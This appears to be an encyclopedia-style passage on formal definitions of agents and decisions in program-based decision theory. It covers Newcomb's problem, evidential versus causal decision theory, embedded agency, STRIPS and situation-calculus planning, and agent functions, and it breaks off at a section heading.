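# Formal definitions of an agent and a decision in program-based decision theory

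## Newcomb's problem and the agent as part of the world

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, firm or machine, should choose among its options. The ordinary theory starts with a fixed list of options. It assigns each possible outcome a probability and a utility, which is a number for how much the agent values that outcome, and ranks the options by their probability-weighted average utility. In program-based decision theory, the agent is a computer program running inside the world it acts on, and its code already determines what it will do. A theory of its choices therefore has to define which part of the world is the agent, what its options are, and what "if it had done otherwise" means, all of which the ordinary theory takes for granted.

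Much of this work responds to a single puzzle. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

### The puzzle and its arithmetic

An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor, meaning a process that computes or estimates the agent's output before the agent acts, has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, knows that the predictor is usually right, and can no longer change what is in the boxes.

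| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let p be the predictor's accuracy, the same for people who take one box and people who take two. A one-boxer finds the million whenever the predictor was right, so one-boxing is worth on average

p × 1,000,000.

A two-boxer always has the $1,000 and finds the million only when the predictor was wrong, so two-boxing is worth

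(1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

At p = 0.99, the expected payoffs are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. They are equal when 2,000,000 × p = 1,001,000, which gives p = 0.5005. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff at any p above that, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough to create the puzzle. The threshold depends on the ratio of the prizes. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, puts it at 0.55 when the large prize is only ten times the small one.

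People disagree about how accurate the predictor must be for the problem to be interesting. Nozick presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal doubts this, and also argues that a moderately accurate predictor is realistic, because it could group people by traits such as education or age and predict that each person will choose what most people in their group have chosen before.

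### Dominance against evidence

The averages above are the evidential argument for taking one box. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, and taking both is strong evidence that it is not.

The argument for taking both boxes does not depend on p and compares the options within each column of the table. One option dominates another if it is never worse and is better in at least one state of the world. If the million is in the box, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If the box is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Two-boxing is $1,000 better either way, and the box is already in one state or the other. Gardner gave his 1974 column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, over to comments by Nozick, who strengthened the argument by supposing that the opaque box is transparent on its far side and that someone has been looking into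 it for a week. That onlooker can see that the agent would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

Dominance reasoning can mislead, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and is therefore not worth doing. He overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing. The dominance argument for two-boxing also depends on how the columns of the payoff table are labeled. If they are labeled "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong", two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or $0, and neither option dominates.

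The dispute is over whether a correlation between act and state is enough to make dominance reasoning invalid, or whether the act must influence the state. Nozick argued that influence is required, using a story about heredity. A man knows that his father was one of two men, one of whom died in his thirties of a genetic disease. The gene for the disease also inclines people towards scholarship. The man would enjoy academic life a little more than professional baseball, but he picks baseball because that choice would be evidence that he lacks the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since nothing the man does now can alter who his father was. He acknowledged that the story proves only so much, because anyone who offers a clear case as a parallel to an unclear one must also explain why the second is less clear. One-boxers who offer their own parallels must do the same.

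The best argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. Defenders of two-boxing usually reply that the problem rewards irrationality, as any problem could if it were designed to pay people for a bad choice. Some concede, in a view described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a person who sees the problem coming would do well to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box remains irrational when the time comes.

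Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* about Newcomb's problem, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both; most of the rest thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent. Neal, writing 57 years after Nozick, still finds no consensus. He would take both boxes if the predictor works from statistics, but only one if it accurately simulates the agent's thoughts, because the agent then cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation whose choice determines what is in the box. The second case is realistic for an agent that is a program, because anyone who has a copy of the program can run it.

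### Two theories and one formula

Evidential decision theory (EDT) turns the argument for one box into a general rule: choose the act a with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o).

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of o, and P(o | a) is the probability of o given that the agent does a. Probability theory defines P(o | a) as P(o and a) / P(a), which makes sense only if P(a) is not zero, a condition that causes considerable trouble later.

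Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they bring about. The philosopher David Lewis gave one of the standard formulas:

U(a) = Σ P(K) × U(K and a).

Each K is what he called a dependency hypothesis, a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. (U stands for both the utility of a situation and the expected utility of an act.) Two such hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem, "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty". If the agent assigns probability q to the first, one-boxing is worth q × 1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × 1,000,000 + 1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q.

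The two calculations use the same payoffs and differ only in the probability that the box is full. Under EDT, this probability is p for a one-boxer and 1 − p for a two-boxer, while under CDT it is q for both because the act has no effect on the box. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, objected that the evidential rule commends "an irrational policy of managing the news", in which an agent acts to receive good news about matters beyond its control.

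Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, make the common structure explicit. They write expected utility as

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) × U(o),

where x is what the agent has observed and the hooked arrow stands for "in the hypothetical case where the agent does a, the outcome is o". Rival theories fill in the arrow differently and agree on everything else. EDT reads it as ordinary conditional probability. CDT reads it causally, and one popular way to do so is by intervention, that is, by setting the act by hand in a diagram of causes and effects.

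A choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill shows the difference. If we learn that a sensible person took the $1, we can infer from this evidence that she probably had a reason. Perhaps a stranger nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 *instead* of the $100, she would have been $99 poorer. The second statement is an action counterfactual, which describes what would happen if the agent took a certain action, including one it does not take. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that choices should be based on action counterfactuals. Defenders of EDT disagree, but they also need to assign some value to the acts the agent rejects.

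### What "pick the best action" presupposes

Both rules have the same outer form, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, treat as the usual scheme of decision theory and artificial intelligence:

choose argmax f(a), over all a in A.

Here A is the set of available actions, f gives each action a score, and "argmax" means the action with the highest score. The score is V for EDT and U for CDT. The scheme presupposes that somebody has supplied A and that f has a value at every action in A, although the agent will take only one. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, suggests that rival decision theories exist partly because of this need to evaluate actions that will never happen.

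Both requirements are easy to meet for some agents. Demski and Garrabrant describe a person playing a video game. The controller has a fixed set of buttons, so A is obvious. The game is a function from button presses to pictures on the screen, so f has a value for any sequence of presses, whether or not the player makes them. The player is outside the game, so no fact about the game determines what the player will press. They call such agents "dualistic". Their other example is a robot that lives in the environment it is trying to improve. The robot has no function to feed inputs to, only an environment that contains it, and which action it takes is one more fact about that environment. Such a robot is an embedded agent.

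A *program* is a finite list of instructions that a machine can carry out step by step, and its *source code* is the text of those instructions. A *subroutine* is a program that another program runs as one of its own steps and whose result it uses. A program is *deterministic* if the same input always leads to the same output. The *agent program* is the algorithm whose output is the decision. It can have access to its own source code without paradox, because a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build programs that contain and manipulate an accurate description of themselves. Programmers call this technique quining.

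If the agent in Newcomb's problem is a deterministic program that can read its own source code, it is hard to say which actions belong on the list A. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that such a program will select exactly one action. It is then unclear in what sense it could have selected another. For example, if a program's whole text is an instruction to return "both boxes", its author can add a comment that lists "one box" as an option, but the program still cannot return it. The boundary of the agent may also be unclear. Soares and Fallenstein recall an evolutionary search that was meant to design an oscillating circuit but instead turned the tracks on its own circuit board into a radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. Nobody would have listed that among the system's actions beforehand. Soares and Fallenstein set aside the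 problem of specifying A, take A as given and concentrate on f.

The score also has a different problem in each theory. Under EDT, if the program deduces from its code that it will take both boxes, the probability of taking one box is zero, and P(o | one box) becomes 0/0, which is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the rule skips actions of probability zero, so an agent that is certain it will take both boxes never compares that action with another, and takes both boxes. The same holds for any action the agent is certain it will take.

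One might answer that programs are rarely in this position. A program that began by running a complete copy of itself would never finish, because the copy would begin by running another copy, and so on. An agent may therefore have to choose while unsure of its own output, in which case it gives every action a probability above zero. Soares and Fallenstein consider this only a partial remedy. They imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays disturb its hardware. Given that it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged, and it would pay a large sum to be reset. The conditional probability is defined, but it mixes the action's effects with its possible causes.

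CDT avoids the division by zero, since P(K) does not depend on the act, but it has trouble with "K and a". The agent's act does not cause its source code, which somebody wrote earlier, so by causal standards the code is one of the facts to hold fixed. But the code and the input together determine the output. If the code returns "both boxes", that code and one-boxing cannot occur together. A causal theorist can ignore how the code produces the act and treat the act as a single adjustable item. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that this always preserves what matters, because if some choices take more computation than others and the machine can overheat, the consequences depend on how the code produces the act.

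### Why logic alone does not supply the missing values

If the world is a program and the agent is a program inside it, f(a) could instead be defined as the payoff that follows logically from the assumption that the agent does a. Several definitions in later sections start from this idea, and they use a few logical terms.

A *formal system* consists of an exact language, a list of starting sentences called axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A *proof* is a finite sequence of sentences in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a machine can check it. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, a formal system for the whole numbers that can also express statements about what programs output. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency,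 because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods.

In formal logic, "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false. For example, "if 2 + 2 = 5, the opaque box is full" and "if 2 + 2 = 5, the opaque box is empty" are both true.

Soares and Fallenstein show how this affects the scheme in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. In their example, the world program returns a payoff of 3 if the agent program returns High, 2 if it returns Med and 1 if it returns Low, and the agent program always returns Low. Peano arithmetic can prove that the agent program's output is not Med, so it can also prove "if the output is Med, the payoff is 3", although the world program assigns Med a payoff of 2. It can prove the same sentence with a payoff of 1 or 2. These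 proofs are all valid because a false assumption implies everything. A search for provable payoffs can therefore assign Med any score.

People nonetheless reason about false assumptions all the time, and some of their conclusions are better than others. Soares and Fallenstein mention the conjecture that problems whose answers are quick to check are not all quick to solve. We can describe sensibly how the cryptography that protects the Internet would fail if the conjecture were false, and that description would still seem right after someone had proved the conjecture true. What a program-based theory needs is some such disciplined way to suppose that a program returns what it does not return. A definition that claims to provide one has to answer three questions:

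- **What is the agent?** It could be a physical machine, one run of a program, the text of the program, or the mathematical function that the program computes. In Newcomb's problem the answer decides whether a simulation inside the predictor is also the agent.
- **What varies when the agent considers an alternative?** The physical act may vary alone, or the output of the program may vary wherever that program runs.
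- **What stays fixed?** If the contents of the opaque box stay fixed, two-boxing gains $1,000. If the predictor's accuracy stays fixed instead, then at p = 0.99 two-boxing loses $979,000 on average.

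## Actions with preconditions and effects in classical planning

Planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Researchers usually describe an action by a list of preconditions and a list of effects, a format that dates from around 1970. Such descriptions provide a list of available actions and an outcome for each one, whether or not the agent takes it. The rule "choose argmax f(a)" presupposes both.

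### States, actions and plans

Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, presented a planning program for a robot that moves between places and pushes boxes. (The name stands for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver.) In simplified form, a planning problem of the kind they had in mind has four parts:

- A finite set of *facts*, such as "the robot is at a". A *state* is a set of these facts. The facts in the set are true and all the others are false.
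- A set of *actions*. Each action a comes with three sets of facts: its preconditions, pre(a); the facts it makes true, add(a); and the facts it makes false, del(a).
- An *initial state*.
- A *goal*, which is a condition that some states satisfy.

An agent can execute action a in state s if s contains every fact in pre(a). The next state is then

result(a, s) = (s minus del(a)) plus add(a).

A *plan* is a sequence of actions that the agent can execute from the initial state to reach a state that satisfies the goal. In Fikes and Nilsson's own, more general version, a state is any collection of logical formulas, and a theorem prover checks whether the preconditions and the goal follow from it.

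Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, an earlier technical note with the same title, worked through a small example. A robot is at place a, box B is at b and box C is at c. The goal is to have B at k and C anywhere except c. There are two kinds of action. The action goto(x, y) requires the robot to be at x, deletes that fact and adds "the robot is at y". The action push(u, x, y) requires both the robot and the box u to be at x, deletes both facts and puts both at y. The program finds a plan with three steps:

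| Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (initial state) | | robot at a, B at b, C at c |
| goto(a, c) | robot at a | robot at c, B at b, C at c |
| push(C, c, b) | robot at c, C at c | robot at b, B at b, C at b |
| push(B, b, k) | robot at b, B at b | robot at k, B at k, C at b |

The second step removes C from c and brings the robot to B. The robot could not have started with push(B, b, k), because it was not yet at b.

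Both boxes are still in place after the first step because the description of goto does not mention them. Nilsson and Fikes adopted the convention that an action's description names only what the action changes, and everything else stays as it was. When an agent considers an alternative, planning therefore holds fixed every fact that whoever wrote the action descriptions left off the lists.

Fikes and Nilsson also distinguished an operator, their term for the description of an action, from the routine that moves the robot. The program applies operators to its model of the world while it plans, and the robot runs the routines afterwards. The model includes the robot's location among the boxes but nothing about the program doing the planning, so the planner is a dualistic agent in Demski and Garrabrant's terms.

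### The situation calculus

A second formalism from the same period describes actions in logic alone. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) defines a *situation* as the complete state of the universe at an instant. A *fluent* is a function of situations, such as whether it is raining at a given place. The function result(p, a, s) gives the situation that follows when person p carries out action a in situation s. When only one agent acts, p can be omitted, leaving result(a, s).

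General laws then become sentences about result. In one of McCarthy and Hayes's examples, if a person is at a safe and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results from the person opening it with that key. The modern notation of Brachman and Levesque (2005) uses a separate symbol, Poss(a, s), for the claim that an agent can perform action a in situation s. They also note that the language has no privileged "current" situation. A sentence about what follows from picking up a box means the same whether or not anyone ever picks it up.

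That feature avoids the problem false assumptions cause in ordinary logic. Laws about actions of that type determine the value of result(a, s), and adding the premise that the agent will do something else does not change it. A planner can include the premise that it will take the $100 bill and still derive that taking the $1 bill would leave it with $1.

The formalism has a well-known problem, called the *frame problem*, which is that it can require many extra statements about what actions do not change. McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that a person who looks up a number in the telephone book and dials it will get into conversation. They failed at first because their premises did not imply that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With n actions and m fluents, they might have needed m × n such statements. Under the STRIPS convention, the program carries unmentioned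 facts forward, so their persistence does not have to be proved.

McCarthy and Hayes had another reservation, which bears more directly on action counterfactuals. They thought it was only an approximation to say that an action the agent will not take leads to a definite situation. Suppose someone asks how you would feel tonight if you challenged a certain man to a duel tomorrow and he accepted. You might reply that you cannot imagine the state of mind in which you would do so. Your answer would depend on whether the words came out of your mouth as though somebody else controlled your voice or somebody had given you a drug that made you belligerent. McCarthy and Hayes concluded that the function *result* is defined only in certain representations of the world and not in the world itself, and they called this a "blemish" on the formalism.

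The approximation is often good enough. In another of their examples, a Mr. Smith declines an offer of $250 for his car. The situation in which he sells is incomplete, since nothing determines what he would be thinking or how quickly he would go back to his office, but it contains enough for him to decide against selling. The approximation becomes risky when an omitted detail affects the payoff, as in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor examines the agent's state of mind.

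### Probabilities, utilities and whole plans

Classical planning assumes that the agent knows the initial state and the effects of its actions. Without that knowledge, a goal is a poor basis for choosing actions. In an example from the textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents*, an agent whose only goal is to minimize its chance of injury in a car accident would never walk down a sidewalk or visit the ground floor of a building. Decision-theoretic planning therefore replaces the goal with a utility for each outcome, and the single next state with a probability for each possible next state. Poole's *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I*, for example, combines the situation calculus with probabilities and utilities. The usual aim is to find the plan with the highest expected utility.

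The philosopher John Pollock examined the foundations of this approach. Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, first sided with causal decision theory, on the strength of an example that he credits to Robert Stalnaker. Smoking is pleasant and harmless, but a certain gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. Smoking is then evidence of a future cancer without being a cause of it, and Pollock thought it clearly wrong to abstain. He defined the causal probability of an outcome O, given an act A, as

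Σ P(B) × P(O | A and B),

where the sum runs over the possible backgrounds B. A background describes everything up to the time of the act that makes a difference to O, which in the example is whether the person has the gene. The formula has the same shape as Lewis's. It takes the probability of each background as it was before the act, puts in the act, and works out the changes forward in time. Pollock noted that most solutions to the frame problem rest on the same idea of a world that evolves in temporal order.

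Pollock's main objection to decision theory was that it tells an agent to compare single acts. He imagined an agent that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a one-ton truck. On a single trip, it can carry the gold, the silver, or both at some risk to the truck's springs. Carrying both may well have the highest expected value. But if there is time for two trips, the agent should move the gold on one and the silver on the other, and comparing single acts would not lead it to do that. Acts can also affect each other's value. Whether to go to the bank before or after lunch depends on where one has lunch, so two choices that are each best in isolation may be bad together. Pollock concluded that agents should choose whole plans, and that an act is rational because it is part of a well-chosen plan.

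Plans are hard to rank, though. Suppose an office robot must copy a document and deliver it to either of two offices, and the first office is easier to reach. Delivering to the second office and then recharging the battery is still worth more than only delivering to the first. Delivering to the first and then recharging is worth more again, but we can always add another useful errand to the losing plan. If a plan is acceptable only when no competitor has a higher expected value, almost no plan is acceptable. In *Against Optimality*, Pollock raised the same objection to existing planning algorithms, because plans differ in scope and interact with plans the agent has already adopted.

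One solution is to compare only "universal" plans, which prescribe an action for every situation in the rest of the agent's existence, so nothing can be added to them. Pollock considered this hopeless in practice because an agent that could distinguish only 300 yes-or-no properties would have to plan for 2^300 situations, or about 10^90, which is more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. The options in program-based decision theory are often *policies*, which are complete mappings from possible inputs to outputs. A policy is very close to a universal plan, so Pollock's objection applies to choosing among policies as a practical method. It has less force against using policies to define the ideal choice.

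### Four ways to encode Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem looks easy to encode as a planning problem because it has two actions and a few facts. The four encodings below are illustrations, not proposals from the planning literature. They share three facts: *ready* (the agent has not chosen yet), *full* (the opaque box holds the million) and *has $1,000*. Both actions require *ready*, delete it and give the agent the opaque box. Taking both boxes also adds *has $1,000*. A final state is worth $1,000,000 if it contains *full*, plus $1,000 if it contains *has $1,000*. The encodings differ in how they represent the forecast.

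| How the forecast enters | Take one box | Take both boxes | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Full* is an unknown fact of the initial state | $1,000,000 or $0 | $1,001,000 or $1,000 | The predictor's accuracy has no effect on the choice |
| *Full* is an effect of taking one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | The effect comes before the act |
| *Full* is an effect of an earlier act of prediction | $1,000,000 or $0 | $1,001,000 or $1,000 | The prediction cannot depend on the plan |
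| The program's output is a precondition of each act | $1,000,000, if executable | $1,000, if executable | Only one of the acts is executable |

The most natural encoding treats *full* as an unknown fact, with two possible initial states, one where *full* holds and one where it doesn't. Neither action adds or deletes *full*, so the box's contents don't change, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either state. This is the dominance argument for taking both boxes. It follows here from the convention that actions leave unmentioned facts unchanged, so choosing this encoding already settles the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers.

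The action descriptions do not include the predictor's accuracy, p. The planner could use p to set the probability of *full* in the initial state, but, as in CDT, that probability does not affect which option is better. Suppose the planner expects to take both boxes and sets the probability to 0.01 because the predictor is right 99% of the time. It will still take both boxes, for an expected $11,000, and its model cannot describe how it could have done better.

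Alternatively, *full* could be an effect of the act, on the add list of taking one box and the delete list of taking both. One-boxing then yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. If effects can have probabilities, this model can also represent an imperfect predictor. If taking one box leads to *full* with probability p and taking both leads to *full* with probability 1 − p, the expected values are the ones EDT gives.

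The syntax allows this, because any fact may go on an add list. But an add list is meant to contain the facts that an action makes true, and the contents of the box were settled earlier. The mistake leads to a wrong prediction if the agent can first shred the contents of the opaque box, an action that deletes *full*. According to the encoding, an agent that shreds the contents and then takes only that box ends up with a million dollars, because the second action adds *full* again, but in reality the box is empty.

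Counting evidence as an effect would also reverse the result in the smoking example. Abstaining from smoking could then have "no gene" on its add list, and a planner would abstain to get rid of the gene. The form of an action description does not distinguish a gene from a predictor, so the person who writes the lists has to decide each case in advance.

Pollock found a similar ambiguity in Buridan, a probabilistic planner. Buridan represents an action as a set of triggers, each with a probability and an effect. If a trigger holds when the agent acts, its effect follows with that probability. In the smoking example, a single trigger that always holds gives the evidential probability of cancer, while using "has the gene" and "lacks the gene" as two triggers gives the causal probability. If some triggers include the relevant background and others do not, the result is a mixture that Pollock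 thought was probably meaningless. In Newcomb's problem, a trigger that always holds gives the calculation that favors taking one box, and the triggers *full* and *not full* give the calculation that favors taking two.

A more faithful model would include the predictor's earlier act of prediction. Planning formalisms allow events other than the agent's actions. McCarthy, in *Actions and Other Events in Situation Calculus*, calls such events internal and describes their effects with the usual kind of axioms. The model can then start in a state s0 with an event *predict* that adds *ready* and is meant to add *full* only if the agent is going to take one box.

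The usual kind of axiom cannot express that condition. The next state, result(predict, s0), depends on the event and on s0, and on nothing else. Now compare two plans: "predict, then take one box" and "predict, then take both boxes". They have the same first step from the same initial state, so they pass through the same second state. *Full* is either in that state or not, and it cannot be there under one plan and absent under the other. Making the effects of *predict* conditional does not help, since an ordinary conditional effect tests the state at the time of the event and the agent's later action is not part of that state. The comparison between the two plans therefore comes out as in the first encoding, and taking both boxes is $1,000 better. (Some formalisms discussed later give the environment access to the agent's policy, which removes this restriction.)

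Putting the agent's intention into the state gives a coherent encoding, but it describes an agent that can act before the predictor does, whereas in Newcomb's problem the agent starts to deliberate when the boxes are already on the table. The encoding adds an action *commit to one box* before the prediction, and *predict* adds *full* if that commitment is present. The best plan is then to commit to one box, wait for the prediction and take both boxes, for $1,001,000. To exclude this plan, taking both boxes must also require that the commitment is absent. A planner will then commit to one box and take one box, which matches the two-boxers' concession about cultivating a disposition in advance.

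If the agent is a deterministic program, its code exists before the prediction and the predictor can read it. The state can include the program's output as another fact, either *outputs one* or *outputs both*. If the predictor is perfect, *full* is true with *outputs one* and false with *outputs both*. The agent does only what its program outputs, so each action should have the matching fact as a precondition.

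There is now no backward effect, and the forecast and the act agree, but only one action is executable. If the initial state contains *outputs both*, then taking one box is not executable, just like pushing a box that is in another room, and the result formula assigns it no value. The planner returns the only action it can execute, which is whatever its program outputs. If the planner *is* that program, it cannot look up the fact in the initial state, because its own search determines which of the two facts is there.

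The planner could instead treat both initial states as possible. In one, taking one box is executable and earns $1,000,000, while in the other, taking both is executable and earns $1,000. The first state is clearly better, but a planner ranks actions, and no action leads from the second state to the first. To base a choice on this difference, one would have to treat the program's output as what the agent chooses, as several program-based accounts do.

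Dropping the preconditions and letting the agent *try* either act also fails to restore the choice. Pollock considered basing decision theory on trying because people often fail at what they set out to do, but he found that trying has preconditions too. Someone who has watched a wooden block burn up in an incinerator cannot try to paint it red, because he believes the block is gone. What an agent can try thus depends on its internal state, and for a deterministic program that state also determines what it will try.

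### Alternatives for a deterministic machine

McCarthy and Hayes anticipated this difficulty. They wrote that an intelligent program must be able to show that it has alternatives "without denying that it is a deterministic machine", and they offered a definition of *can* as the solution.

They represent the world as a system of connected automata, which are devices whose internal states change at each clock tick according to fixed rules and the signals they receive. To find out what one automaton can do, they disconnect the lines that carry its output signals to the rest of the system and replace them with inputs that an outsider could set to anything. The automaton can bring about a condition if some sequence of signals on those lines would lead the system to satisfy it, whether or not the automaton's own rules would produce that sequence.

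The example has three automata, all of which start in state 0. The second keeps a running total, adding the signal from the first automaton and twice the signal from the third at each tick. The first automaton sends 2 at the first tick and 1 at every tick after that, and the third always sends 0. The total therefore runs 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and is never 1. Under the definition, the first automaton *can* still make it 1, because if we cut its output line and send a 1 at the first tick, the total becomes 1. The third automaton cannot, because the first automaton's 2 takes the total past 1 whatever the third sends. The definition therefore distinguishes what an automaton can do but doesn't from what it cannot do.

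McCarthy and Hayes claimed that, to a first approximation, an automaton should use this notion of "can" internally when it decides what to do by reasoning. It has not yet computed what it will do, so it can properly regard every sequence of its outputs as open. They treated the sentence "if I had struck this match yesterday, it would have lit" in the same way. They imagined breaking the nerves where they leave the head, sending the signals for striking a match, and seeing whether the match lights. A later formalism uses much the same idea when it sets a variable in a causal graph by hand.

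Whether a person can do something depends on where we cut between him and the rest of the world. If we cut at his joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If we cut at the nerves that lead to the muscles, his strength limits what he can do, but he can still ride a unicycle without having learned. If we cut further in, at a hypothetical organ that makes decisions and passes them to the rest of the brain, he cannot dial the President's secret telephone number, because he does not know it. McCarthy and Hayes thought that several of these notions of "can" were useful and that nobody should look for a single best one. The notion would be superfluous if we continued cutting inwards until a person could do only what he actually does, as happens in the fourth encoding of Newcomb's problem.

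In Newcomb's problem, the definition restores both options and recommends taking both boxes. Suppose the predictor contains a copy of the agent and has run it. Cutting the agent's output line leaves the copy's line connected, so the copy's output still determines what is in the opaque box. An agent whose program takes one box "can" therefore get $1,001,000, although no agent ever gets that amount from a perfect predictor. Cutting the copy's line too and feeding both lines the same signal would make taking one box the better choice, but that amounts to treating the agent and its copy as one automaton, and McCarthy and Hayes offer little support for doing so.

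"Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence" discusses how to divide the world into automata. In its example, a Martian looks at a room full of people and groups all the heads into one automaton and all the bodies into another. A second Martian, who sees separate people, could reply that each head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads. By that standard, an agent and its copy are almost completely separate, since they need not exchange any signals. The standard does not account for the connection between them, which is that they compute the same thing.

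McCarthy (2005) returned to the subject in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, with a two-part theory in the situation calculus. The first part uses *result* to specify what would follow from each action, without specifying which action occurs. Under the second, the agent does the action whose result it prefers. In his example, "greedy John" can do A1, which would leave him with $2 million, or A2, which would leave him with $1 million. He prefers to be richer, so A1 occurs. The theory is deterministic, but A2 keeps its value of $1 million even though John doesn't do it, because the proof that he does A1 relies on that value and never contradicts it.

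On this account, whether a system has a choice depends on how it works internally. A chess program that compares the consequences of its moves has choices in McCarthy's sense, but one that looks up the same moves in a stored table does not. Newcomb's predictor would treat both kinds of program alike, because it fills the box according to what the agent will do, regardless of how the agent arrives at that action.

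McCarthy's theory does not determine an answer to Newcomb's problem until somebody specifies result for each act, and the four encodings show how much the answer depends on that specification. McCarthy wrote that the situations an agent computes are approximate, not full states of the world, and that part of the problem of building human-level AI is to invent "what kind of entity Result(a, s) shall be taken to be". He also left aside cases in which people want fewer options, such as burning one's bridges, and found the conditions for them too difficult to formalize. One possible reason he gave for wanting fewer options is that a commitment about future actions can bring a benefit now. An agent that meets a predictor is in a similar position, except that it has had no opportunity to make the commitment.

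### Where planning and program-based accounts agree

Most planning problems contain no predictor. The robot that has to move B to k works among boxes that do not respond to its code. Its program affects the world only through the robot's movements, so we get the same final positions whether we vary the movement alone, the signal on one output line, or the program's output wherever the program runs. A program-based account that works as intended will therefore recommend the same plan as an ordinary planner, which is much simpler to build.

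Evidential and causal calculations also agree in such cases. Pollock's paper includes a theorem that if the act is statistically independent of every background, the causal probability of an outcome equals its ordinary conditional probability. Newcomb's problem violates this condition because the act is correlated with the contents of the box, and the smoking example violates it because the act is correlated with the gene. But the gene does not compute or forecast the output of the agent's program. Varying that output therefore doesn't change the gene, and smoking remains the better choice, as in Pollock's causal calculation.

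Planning can go wrong even without a predictor if the world contains a second copy of the agent. For example, suppose two robots with the same program are in mirror-image positions on either side of a narrow door. Each can go through the door, which is quick unless both try it at once, or take a long corridor, which is slow but always free. If the planner models the other robot as an object that stays where it is, both robots will choose the door and jam. If it instead compares the outcome when their shared program returns "door" with the outcome when it returns "corridor", both robots will take the corridor.

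## The agent as a program that maps inputs to outputs

The two robots at the door are separate machines running the same program, so whether they are one agent or two depends on the definition of "agent." The program reads the robots' sensors and has an output for each input it might receive. A full description of its behavior is therefore a mapping from inputs to outputs, and any single act is one entry in that mapping.

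### Function, program and machine

Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, call anything an agent if we can view it as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, such as wheels or a screen. What the sensors deliver at one instant is a *percept*. Russell and Norvig then separate three things:

- The *agent function* assigns an action to every possible sequence of percepts. It is a mathematical object, which one could in principle write out as a table with a row for each sequence. In the terms of program-based decision theory, it is a policy.
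- The *agent program* is the code that computes the function.
- The *architecture* is the machine that runs the program and connects it to the sensors and actuators.

Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty. If the square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt. Otherwise, it moves to the other square. One program for this function stores every percept and looks up the whole sequence in a table, which needs 4^T rows for sequences of length T because there are four possible percepts. Another program applies three short rules to the current percept. Someone watching the vacuum cleaner could not tell which program it was running. McCarthy's two chess programs, one that compares moves and one that looks them up, are also different programs that compute the same function.

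The table is useful only as a definition. For chess it would have at least 10^150 rows, while the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms.

One program can also produce different functions on different machines. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, make the machine an explicit part of the definition. In each time step, the machine M takes the program l, the program's internal state and the current percept, and produces a new internal state and an action. Running l on M for every possible sequence of percepts gives the agent function

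f = Agent(l, M).

A machine can execute only a limited number of instructions in each time step. If the program has not finished by the end of the step, the agent may do nothing, so the same program can implement a different agent function on a slower machine. A chess program that searched every line to the end of the game would find the best move, but it would lose on time under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian look for the best program for a given machine because the best agent function may be one that no program can implement on that machine.

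Russell and Norvig's rational agent takes, after each sequence of percepts, the action with the highest expected performance given that evidence. Russell and Subramanian's perfectly rational agent has the function f with the highest average value over all the environments it might face, so f can be chosen before any percept arrives. The two definitions lead to the same behavior in Russell and Subramanian's formalism, because the environment's next state depends only on its current state and the agent's action. They can lead to different behavior if the environment contains a predictor that responds to what the agent *would* do.

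### Dai's definition

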